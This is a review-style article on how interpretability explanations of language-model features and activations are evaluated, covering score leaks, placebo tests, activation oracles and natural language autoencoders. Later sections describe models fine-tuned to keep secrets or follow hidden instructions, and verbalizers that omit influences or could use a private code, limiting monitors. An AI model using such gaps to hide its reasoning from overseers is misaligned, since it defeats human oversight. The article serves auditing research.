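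Before testing explanations of a sparse autoencoder's features, researchers need to know whether those features are the right units to explain. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from known features and check whether an autoencoder recovers them. The standard version has 16,384 features, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Autoencoders that reconstructed the activations well did not necessarily find the right features. An explainer could therefore describe an autoencoder's feature perfectly and still give a false picture of the network.

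### Swapping a neuron's value

All of these tests measure when a unit responds, not whether the network uses the response. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of a feature related to sentiment. Researchers need separate tests to show whether the feature predicts the sentiment of a text, whether turning it up changes the sentiment of the output, and whether the model itself relies on it to judge sentiment.

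Huang and colleagues tested the third kind of claim on GPT-2 XL, using the same GPT-4 descriptions whose precision and recall they had found to be low. The intervention asked whether neurons described as responding to a concept also carry that concept to the model's output. For a neuron described as "years", it works like this:

1. Choose a task that the model always gets right and that depends on the concept, such as completing "The year after Y is".
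2. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
3. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one. Everything before the neuron stays the same, and everything after it is computed with the new value.
4. Look at the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

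The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer.

A single neuron out of thousands is unlikely to control an answer alone, so Huang and colleagues also swapped groups of neurons. They picked a few broad concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that covered about 80,000 of the descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by the score of GPT-4's description and swapped a growing share, starting with the highest-scoring. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons and with neurons whose activations closely followed the concept in the test prompts.

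The neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as the random ones. Only those chosen by descriptions about numbers did better than chance, and they still did far worse than the neurons chosen by their activations. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely accounted for about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the concept was probably not spread too widely for a small group of neurons to carry it, and the descriptions did not help to find that group. The comparison between activations and descriptions is a little unfair, though, because the neurons chosen by activation were selected on the test prompts themselves. A description can also be right about what activates a neuron even if the neuron has no effect on the task.

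More recent work suggests that this happens often. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied features in GPT-2 small that respond strongly to one person's name. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Switching off one feature reduced the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.7 for the right name. With fifteen such features switched off together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. The features that responded most selectively also tended to have the weakest effects. This is a small study of one task, but it shows that a feature can contribute to an answer the model would have reached anyway, so an intervention that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't prove that the feature played no part.

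Steering is another, less demanding test by intervention. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) multiply a unit's activation by various factors while the model writes, and a second model judges how often the described concept appears in the text. The score compares the result at the best factor with the result when the unit is switched off. If the concept appears in 10% of texts with the unit off and in 55% at the best factor, the score is 0.5, because the increase is half of the largest possible. Picking the best of several factors somewhat inflates the score, since random variation alone will make one of them look good. Steering also forces activations to levels that may never occur in ordinary text, so it can reveal effects that the unit may not normally have.

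### Whether newer explainers do better

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) directly studied the gap between what activates a unit and what the unit does. They built an agent that writes a separate description of each, plus a third that connects them. In their example, a feature fires on words about cats and makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Among features for which the agent found reliable descriptions of both the input and the effect, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%. If neurons behave similarly, this could partly explain the result of Huang and colleagues, because many of the descriptions may have correctly named what activates a neuron while the neuron affected something else.

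The agent also tests for descriptions that are too broad. Like the agent of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, it tries each description on matching texts and near misses and combines the two success rates into one score. On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B it reached 91.4%, against 78.3% for the agent in *SAGE* (2025). For descriptions of a feature's effect on the output, it scored 66.7%, against 27.8% for an older method that does not revise its answers.

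These gains are real, but they were not measured against known answers. The agent has an advantage because it revises its descriptions until they do well on the same scores used in the comparison. It also writes the test texts from its own description, so it can still miss inputs that nobody thought of, such as the countries of South America. The agent can also feed single words from the model's whole vocabulary into the feature, which would catch some of these cases but not those that depend on a longer context.

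Researchers have also tested newer models on tasks that resemble FIND. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), Yin, Wu and colleagues gave 19 models 96 hidden functions to work out by experiment. OpenAI's o3 did best in five of the six task types. Its accuracy was over 70% on most of the easy functions but averaged below 40% on some hard tasks. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild hidden electronic circuits by applying signals to the pins and observing the results. Claude Opus 5.5 fully succeeded in 21 of 54 trials and GPT-6-Astra in 20, typically after four to six hours of work. With guidance about the circuit's function, GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 25.

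Rebuilding a circuit exactly is much harder than describing what a neuron responds to, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current model would score on FIND. Still, they are a reason not to assume that models have stopped missing exceptions. The best models in late 2026 fail at exact recovery more often than they succeed, and missing one rare case counts as a failure.

### What built functions leave out

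Schwettmann and colleagues call FIND a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities. Every function in it has a short correct description, because somebody wrote the description or the code first, but a learned unit may not have one. The exceptions in FIND are also categories that people already have names for, such as countries in Asia or red gemstones, whereas a network can learn an exception that no ordinary phrase describes. Agents still missed the exceptions in FIND. Failure on built functions is therefore strong evidence against an explainer, while success is only weak evidence for it.

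The known answers are also imperfect when a language model carries out the rule. For most concepts, Vicuna gave high outputs for related words and low outputs for unrelated ones. But related words averaged only 0.40 for "proteins", and unrelated words averaged 0.71 for one abstract concept about classes of things. An explainer could lose points for accurately describing how those two functions behave.

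The largest difference between FIND's functions and a reward model is how many factors affect the output at once, since FIND's composed functions combine only two parts. Tests that inject a known bias into a real reward model or plant a known behaviour in a whole language model are closer to a real audit, because the explainer has to find the bias or behaviour among everything else the model has learned.

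## Placebo tests: high scores without a correct description

A drug trial compares a treatment with a pill that lacks the active ingredient. If patients recover equally well on both, their recovery is no evidence that the drug works. Researchers have started to test description scores similarly, by removing what a score is supposed to measure, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged, and checking whether the score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scoring formulas this way by corrupting correct labels. Others have since tested the whole procedure by using an untrained network or removing the description.

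### Networks with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores separate a trained language model from one that has learned nothing. The researchers compared five versions of Pythia, a family of open models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as input to the network.

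| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Untrained | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Fully randomised | random, with the mean and spread of the trained weights | random |
| Partly randomised | random, with the mean and spread of the trained weights | learned |
| Noise | learned | new random numbers each time a token appears |

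They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of the features and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the trained version's scores overlapped with those of the three versions with random or untrained weights. Only the noise version scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

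The noise version has fully trained weights, so training alone did not produce high scores. In the other four versions, a given token always enters the network as the same list of numbers. A random network scrambles the embedding of "papers" in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for the word. One feature from an untrained network fired on "papers", and the explainer correctly named that word. Heap and colleagues used toy models to show that random layers can preserve or even increase this kind of sparse structure. They did not determine which of the two happens in the language models.

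So a description can score highly because it correctly predicts when a feature fires, without being evidence that the network learned a concept. Some descriptions also made a feature sound more sophisticated than it was. In a fully randomised network, one feature fired on the letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

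A different measurement did separate the versions. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy of the feature is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but in the random models it stayed low. The trained version of the largest model also had features with both high entropy and a high description score, which suggests that it had learned something beyond single words. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average description scores are insufficient to show what a network has learned, not that autoencoders miss it.

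### Features with near-random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model, mostly Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version froze each feature's decoder direction at its random starting value. A softer version let the direction move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. A third version froze the encoder, which largely determines when each feature fires.

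For each autoencoder, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random features from up to 15 top-activating passages each. It then used each description to sort 50 activating and 50 random passages, so guessing would score 0.5. The softer version averaged 0.88 and a normal autoencoder 0.90. Scores were also close on two other standard tests. One checks whether a single feature tracks a topic such as sentiment, and the random baseline scored 0.69 and the normal autoencoder 0.72. The other checks whether editing features can change one fact in the model's output without changing related facts, and the random baseline scored 0.73 and the normal autoencoder 0.72.

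The softer version is only partly random, because it leaves a lot of room for learning. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that starts out unrelated to a concept can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter versions did worse. With fully frozen directions, the fact-editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7. The frozen encoder is the closest to a true placebo here, because descriptions are about when a feature fires, which the autoencoder could still learn in the other two versions.

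The softer version is still informative because Korznikov and colleagues observed that the directions in normal autoencoders also stay near their random starting points during training. Good scores therefore can't establish that the network uses those directions. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders.

### Test items that give away the answer

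In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) wrote simple rules that ignore both the description and the text and use only traces of how software built the test items. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their descriptions and scores. They cover 500 randomly chosen features of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs by language-model scorers. In a typical run, the scorer sees 20 passages that activate the feature and five that do not, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

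The leak comes from the number of marked tokens. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the software marks some at random. It marks as many as the average number of tokens with any activation in the activating passages, rounded up. This average includes tokens with activations too weak to be marked in the activating passages. Suppose a feature fires strongly on "Tuesday" and weakly on the word before it. Each activating passage then has one mark and each non-activating passage has two, so anyone who notices this can answer every question without the description. One stored run had this pattern, with an average of 3.6 marks in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones.

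Chen's rule answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the number used for non-activating passages. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. Chen gave the rule that number for each run, an advantage the scorers did not have. A second rule, which works without the number, answers "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.905. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, so Chen then ran a preregistered test on 500 new features, where the rule scored 0.902 and the scorers 0.844. The comparison was inconclusive on a small set of 27 runs for a Gemma model. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the scoring software. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the items in every run, which is good evidence that it is correct.

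In other pipelines, the position of a token or mark can reveal much of the answer. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the activating ones peak on the ninth token, which is the middle one. A "simulator" that always predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest has an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. In items that Chen built to follow EleutherAI's current code, every non-activating passage has a mark at one fixed position, where only 4.3% of activating passages have one. Checking that position alone gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

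For each neuron, OpenAI's 2023 data list the five top-activating passages first. On 400 of those neurons, predicting 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's simulator, which was not given this order, averaged 0.160. A predictor can therefore get much of the achievable score on these sets by knowing which passages activate the neuron, without knowing which words are responsible. Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already found that scores fell significantly when the test used only random passages, although its features still beat the baselines.

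### Whether the scorers used the leaks

A leak shows only that a scorer could have reached its score without the description. Chen's follow-up tests suggest that the leaks had little influence on at least one scorer. Llama-3.1-70b accepted activating passages at least as often when they had the same number of marks as the non-activating ones. The same was true of gemini-2.0-flash, but it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. This drop may occur because passages with an unusual peak are harder to judge, though Llama's rate on the same passages fell by only about four points.

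Removing the leak is a more direct test. For any rule $g$ that uses only the marks, balanced accuracy has an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{BA}(g)\le\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big)$$

$P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in activating and non-activating passages. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 1 if the marks always differ, in which case a rule based on the marks can be perfect, and 0 if the distributions are the same, in which case every such rule scores one half. Chen therefore gave each non-activating passage the mark pattern of an activating one. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, while the score of Llama-3.1-70b changed by 0.001.

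So counting marks did not inflate Llama's fuzzing score. The leak still removes the usual reason for trusting such a score, because we can't tell from the score whether the scorer used the description or the marks.

For simulation, Chen built new test sets without the position leak, using 64-token windows of ordinary web text cut so that the peak could be anywhere. The sets covered 49 features. The scorer Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The middle-token rule fell to 0.003. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both models' scores pass the placebo test because they nearly disappear when the descriptions are shuffled.

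The correlation can also be split to show how much of it comes from picking the right words:

$$r=c_{\text{token}}\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}+\eta\hat\eta\,c_{\text{passage}}$$

Here $c_{\text{token}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens, and $c_{\text{passage}}$ is the correlation between the real and simulated passage averages. The quantity $\eta$ is the score one would get by predicting each passage's true average for all its tokens, and $\hat\eta$ is the same quantity for the simulated activations. For Jev, the first term contributed 0.285 and the second 0.045, so most of its score came from telling words apart within a passage.

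Jev had scored higher, at 0.478, on Neuronpedia's own passages. A controlled comparison suggested that passage length explained the difference, rather than the middle-token leak. Cutting windows from 64 to 17 tokens raised the score by 0.084, whereas centring the peak lowered it slightly. Two pipelines can therefore give the same description different scores for reasons unrelated to its quality.

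Chen limits the conclusion to score levels and does not claim that published rankings are wrong. Jev's ranking of the 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages agreed fairly well with its ranking on the new windows (rank correlation 0.73), and a preregistered test did not show that the leak had reordered the features. It is unknown whether that test would detect a real reordering, because the position leak that Chen planted on purpose raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking.

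### Settings that should not matter

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* gives a separate reason to doubt rankings. Its researchers kept the features fixed and varied four other things: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, and the wording of the description. They did this for about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation:

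$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator measures how much features differ from one another, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ measures how much one feature's score changes with the setting. If the first is three times the second, the ICC is 0.75, which is good by the paper's standard, while anything below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when features do not differ consistently. Each cell below gives the Pythia value first and the Apertus value second.

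| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Some of the instability across text collections may reflect real differences in the text, since a feature for legal terms has little to respond to in computer code. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both broad collections. Differences in the type of text also don't explain why scores changed with the draw of examples. With simulation or detection, the ten best features on one draw and the ten best on another had about as many in common as two random selections of ten from 250, which share fewer than one on average. An auditor who picks the features with the best-scoring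 descriptions for closer study may therefore be choosing largely at random. Comparing the descriptions would not reveal the problem, because they stayed similar even when their scores changed.

The four settings together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, on every measure and for both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. One pair of autoencoder types differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing, so the size of a difference depends on the measure. The experiment compared only three types, which may be about equally good. Methods that differ more could show a larger effect. The ICC can also be low because all features are about equally easy to describe, so small errors change their order.

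This experiment could not have found Chen's leaks because, as Chen points out, a leak that is present under every setting adds no variation. Variation also doesn't imply a leak, since a leak-free test can still give a different ranking on every draw.

### Comparing a score with a null

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Heap and colleagues' analysis of random networks fits this definition if the claim is that a feature reflects something learned.

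The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a null model, a version of the system without the mechanism in question. Researchers compute a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the real network, repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies, and count how many copies do at least as well:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

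With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tested this on BERT using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the network. A random network's activations still carry a good deal of information about which words were in the review, enough to predict sentiment fairly well. Comparing the probes only with guessing therefore gave the network credit for information that was already in the text.

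One placebo test randomizes a model's layers but keeps its learned embeddings, to measure what the trained layers add. Another shuffles the labels, to check whether a method finds patterns in noise. An auditor could apply the second test to a reward model by shuffling its rewards among the responses to each prompt. If the explainer then reports preferences that score as well as those it reported from the real rewards, the explanation scores are not evidence about the reward model.

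Chen turns the same reasoning into a rule for publishing scores. Let $S(e)$ be the score with the real description, $S(\tilde e)$ the score with a shuffled one, and $G$ a set of rules, chosen in advance, that ignore the description. The score counts as evidence about the description only if

$$S(e)>\max_{g\in G}S(g)\quad\text{and}\quad S(\tilde e)\le\max_{g\in G}S(g)$$

Papers should then report the score beside that of the best such rule. The stored fuzzing runs fail the first condition, at 0.838 against 0.969. Jev's result on the new windows meets both conditions when $G$ consists of rules that use a fixed position. The standard depends on the rules in $G$, so it will miss a leak that nobody has thought of. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends also reporting at least one measure of stability, preferably from repeated random draws, because these take little compute and often reveal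 the most instability.

A description can meet all these standards and still name the wrong property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, if longer responses also tend to be more thorough, a description that names either length or thoroughness will beat a shuffled description, and more responses of the same kind will not show which one is right. The paper recommends richer tests of the system, usually through targeted interventions.

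## Translating a model's activations into text

The methods described so far work from example texts. An activation verbalizer does not need them. It is a language model that researchers train to write text about another model's activations. Its input is usually all the activations at one layer for one or more tokens, rather than a single unit's value. Its output is about what the target model represented at that point in one particular text, not about which inputs make a unit respond.

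### Oracles trained on known answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the software adds one of the target's activations, scaled to the length of the oracle's own activation there. With $h$ for the oracle's activation and $v$ for the target's, the result is

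$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Nobody has a list of true statements about activations, so the training questions are about the source text, where the answers are known. In some conversations, an instruction tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate, and the oracle must answer a question about the chatbot's tone from the activations alone. Other questions ask whether a film review is positive, or which tokens came just before or after the activations. The training set had about a million examples, and training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one data-centre GPU.

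The researchers then tested the oracles on information that the source text did not contain. They used 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the target's text, without its activations, did better than the oracle. The oracles also guess often, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

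### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

An oracle needs known answers for its training, and afterwards it needs somebody to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove both requirements. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, trains two models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a rebuilt activation $\hat h(z)$. Training tries to make the average squared error small:

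$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely. Anthropic explains that nobody can check a description directly against what an activation encodes, so it judges descriptions by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from them.

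The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

It typically stood at 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

This loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style, much as a policy's training penalises drift from its starting model. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. In the finished versions, paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it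 into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code.

The descriptions have helped researchers find at least one problem in training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English paired with responses still in the original language. They doubt anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question.

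### Models trained to explain themselves

Both methods use a copy of the target as the verbalizer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a copy has an advantage over other models, using Llama-3.1-8B as the target. They inserted the directions of sparse autoencoder features into various explainers and trained each explainer to reproduce the features' existing descriptions from Neuronpedia. They then tested the explainers on new features and on whole activations. For the features, a language model rated how closely each description matched the existing one. For whole activations, the score was the correlation between simulated and real activations. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

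| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen3-8B did, and better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But its close relatives did about as well, so the advantage does not depend on being the same model. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute it to how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. The 70-billion-parameter model's result supports this, because it used a trained conversion between the two sets of activations, and the same model scored only 63.9 and 12.6 with a random starting conversion. The first column measures agreement with existing descriptions, so an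 explainer could score well there by reproducing their mistakes.

In two further tests, the explainer had to predict how the output of a target model, Qwen3-8B, would change after an intervention. In one, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, a trained Llama 58.1%, and Qwen without this training 8.9%. In the other, the researchers replaced some of the target's activations, and the trained copy of Qwen was right 64.0% of the time and the trained Llama 54.1%. The hint result is weaker evidence of access to internal computations, because a copy of Qwen could do well by working out how it would itself answer the question.

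### False claims about the input

A verbalizer's claims about the target's input are easy to check, because researchers have the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and distrust single details.

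*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in the four verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet the descriptions also contained a lot of correct information. Given only a description, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

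When Lek and colleagues used the same method to train new verbalizers for three models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The rate stayed flat in Anthropic's own models, but the two teams used different targets and judges.

One example suggests why. The source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two surnames resemble Grizzell. Those surnames may have helped the reconstructor find the right activation, in which case training would have rewarded them.

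The loss can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly calls it horizontal. The reconstructor has to output a single direction. Its lowest possible expected error is

$$2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Left and right average to zero, so the error is 2, exactly as it would be without a description. "Horizontal" rules out half the possibilities and earns nothing.

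Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trained it to remove the noise using the description. In this task, "horizontal" is useful because it excludes up and down. Compared with the standard method, this reduced the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support from 78% to 61% for a Gemma model, from 84% to 72% for a Qwen model, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful on average.

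### Whose knowledge the text contains

A verbalizer is itself a language model. If it can tell from an activation that the input mentions Japan, it can use its own knowledge to answer a question about Japan's currency, without learning anything about what the target model knows. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalizers provide privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

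The first test used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers. Llama-3.1-8B, trained as a verbalizer, answered 64% correctly from activations. The ordinary model also answered 64% correctly when given the input text instead. With Ministral-8B, the verbalizer scored 61% and the ordinary model 68%. Good results on these questions are therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input.

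For a stricter test, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and fine-tuned target models on their biographies. The verbalizer saw only activations from these targets. When the invented facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the verbalizer got the country of origin right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. With made-up countries and foods, accuracy was zero. The researchers also taught made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The verbalizer then answered with these facts 12% to 45% of the time, although the activations could not have contained them.

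Despite the low scores, verbalizers can recover some of these facts. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled test for their oracles, which had more varied training. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The facts may also be hard to recover by any method, because even the fine-tuned target models, which answered open questions about them well, did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

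No one can shuffle the facts for most real activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says oracles are hard to evaluate partly because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. It proposes remedies including better training conversations and activations from several layers at once. These may make oracles more accurate, but they do not remove the ambiguity. An auditor can at least give an ordinary model the same question and the plain text. If that model does equally well, the oracle's answer is not evidence of information beyond the text.

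### Information that never reaches the text

Verbalizers also leave out information present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations.

Oracles were much worse at naming a secret when they had been trained on a model with the same secret. The difference was clearest with models trained to give hints. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so they had apparently learned to leave out a concept that was present throughout their training.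 The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, because those models were harder for every oracle to read.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found a similar omission in a task that matters more for oversight. Models answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A probe on the activation could detect the hint's influence, but the natural language autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little information about its influence. An activation oracle's answers did not match the probe either. Li, Guo and colleagues got good predictions on a similar task, but they had trained their explainer on that exact question. A description that omits an influence is therefore weak evidence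 that the influence is absent.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description might misstate what an activation does even if it makes no false claims about the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link to those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words change the rebuilt activation. The score depends on how well the description locates the activation, and a false account of the activation's role can locate it as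 well as a true one.

Anthropic's results are consistent with this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims are rewarded for being close to the text, and that true claims do better because they are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test any claim about an activation's role.

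Denamganaï proves a more general version. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" everywhere, and the reconstructor undid the swap. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would get the opposite meaning. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will read a description correctly. The proof shows only that such a private code is possible, and the paraphrasing tests are evidence that real verbalizers don't use one.

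Denamganaï also measured how much a reader learns in practice. For each of about 95 conversations per target model, a generator wrote a true account and then false versions with one or two details changed. A language model then ranked the accounts using an autoencoder's description of an activation. Scores were scaled so that 0% was the result with shuffled descriptions and 100% was a perfect ranking. The language model scored 12% for a Qwen target and about 25% for a Gemma target, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. It was much better at telling which conversation a description came from, scoring 58% to 74% on that task for Qwen.

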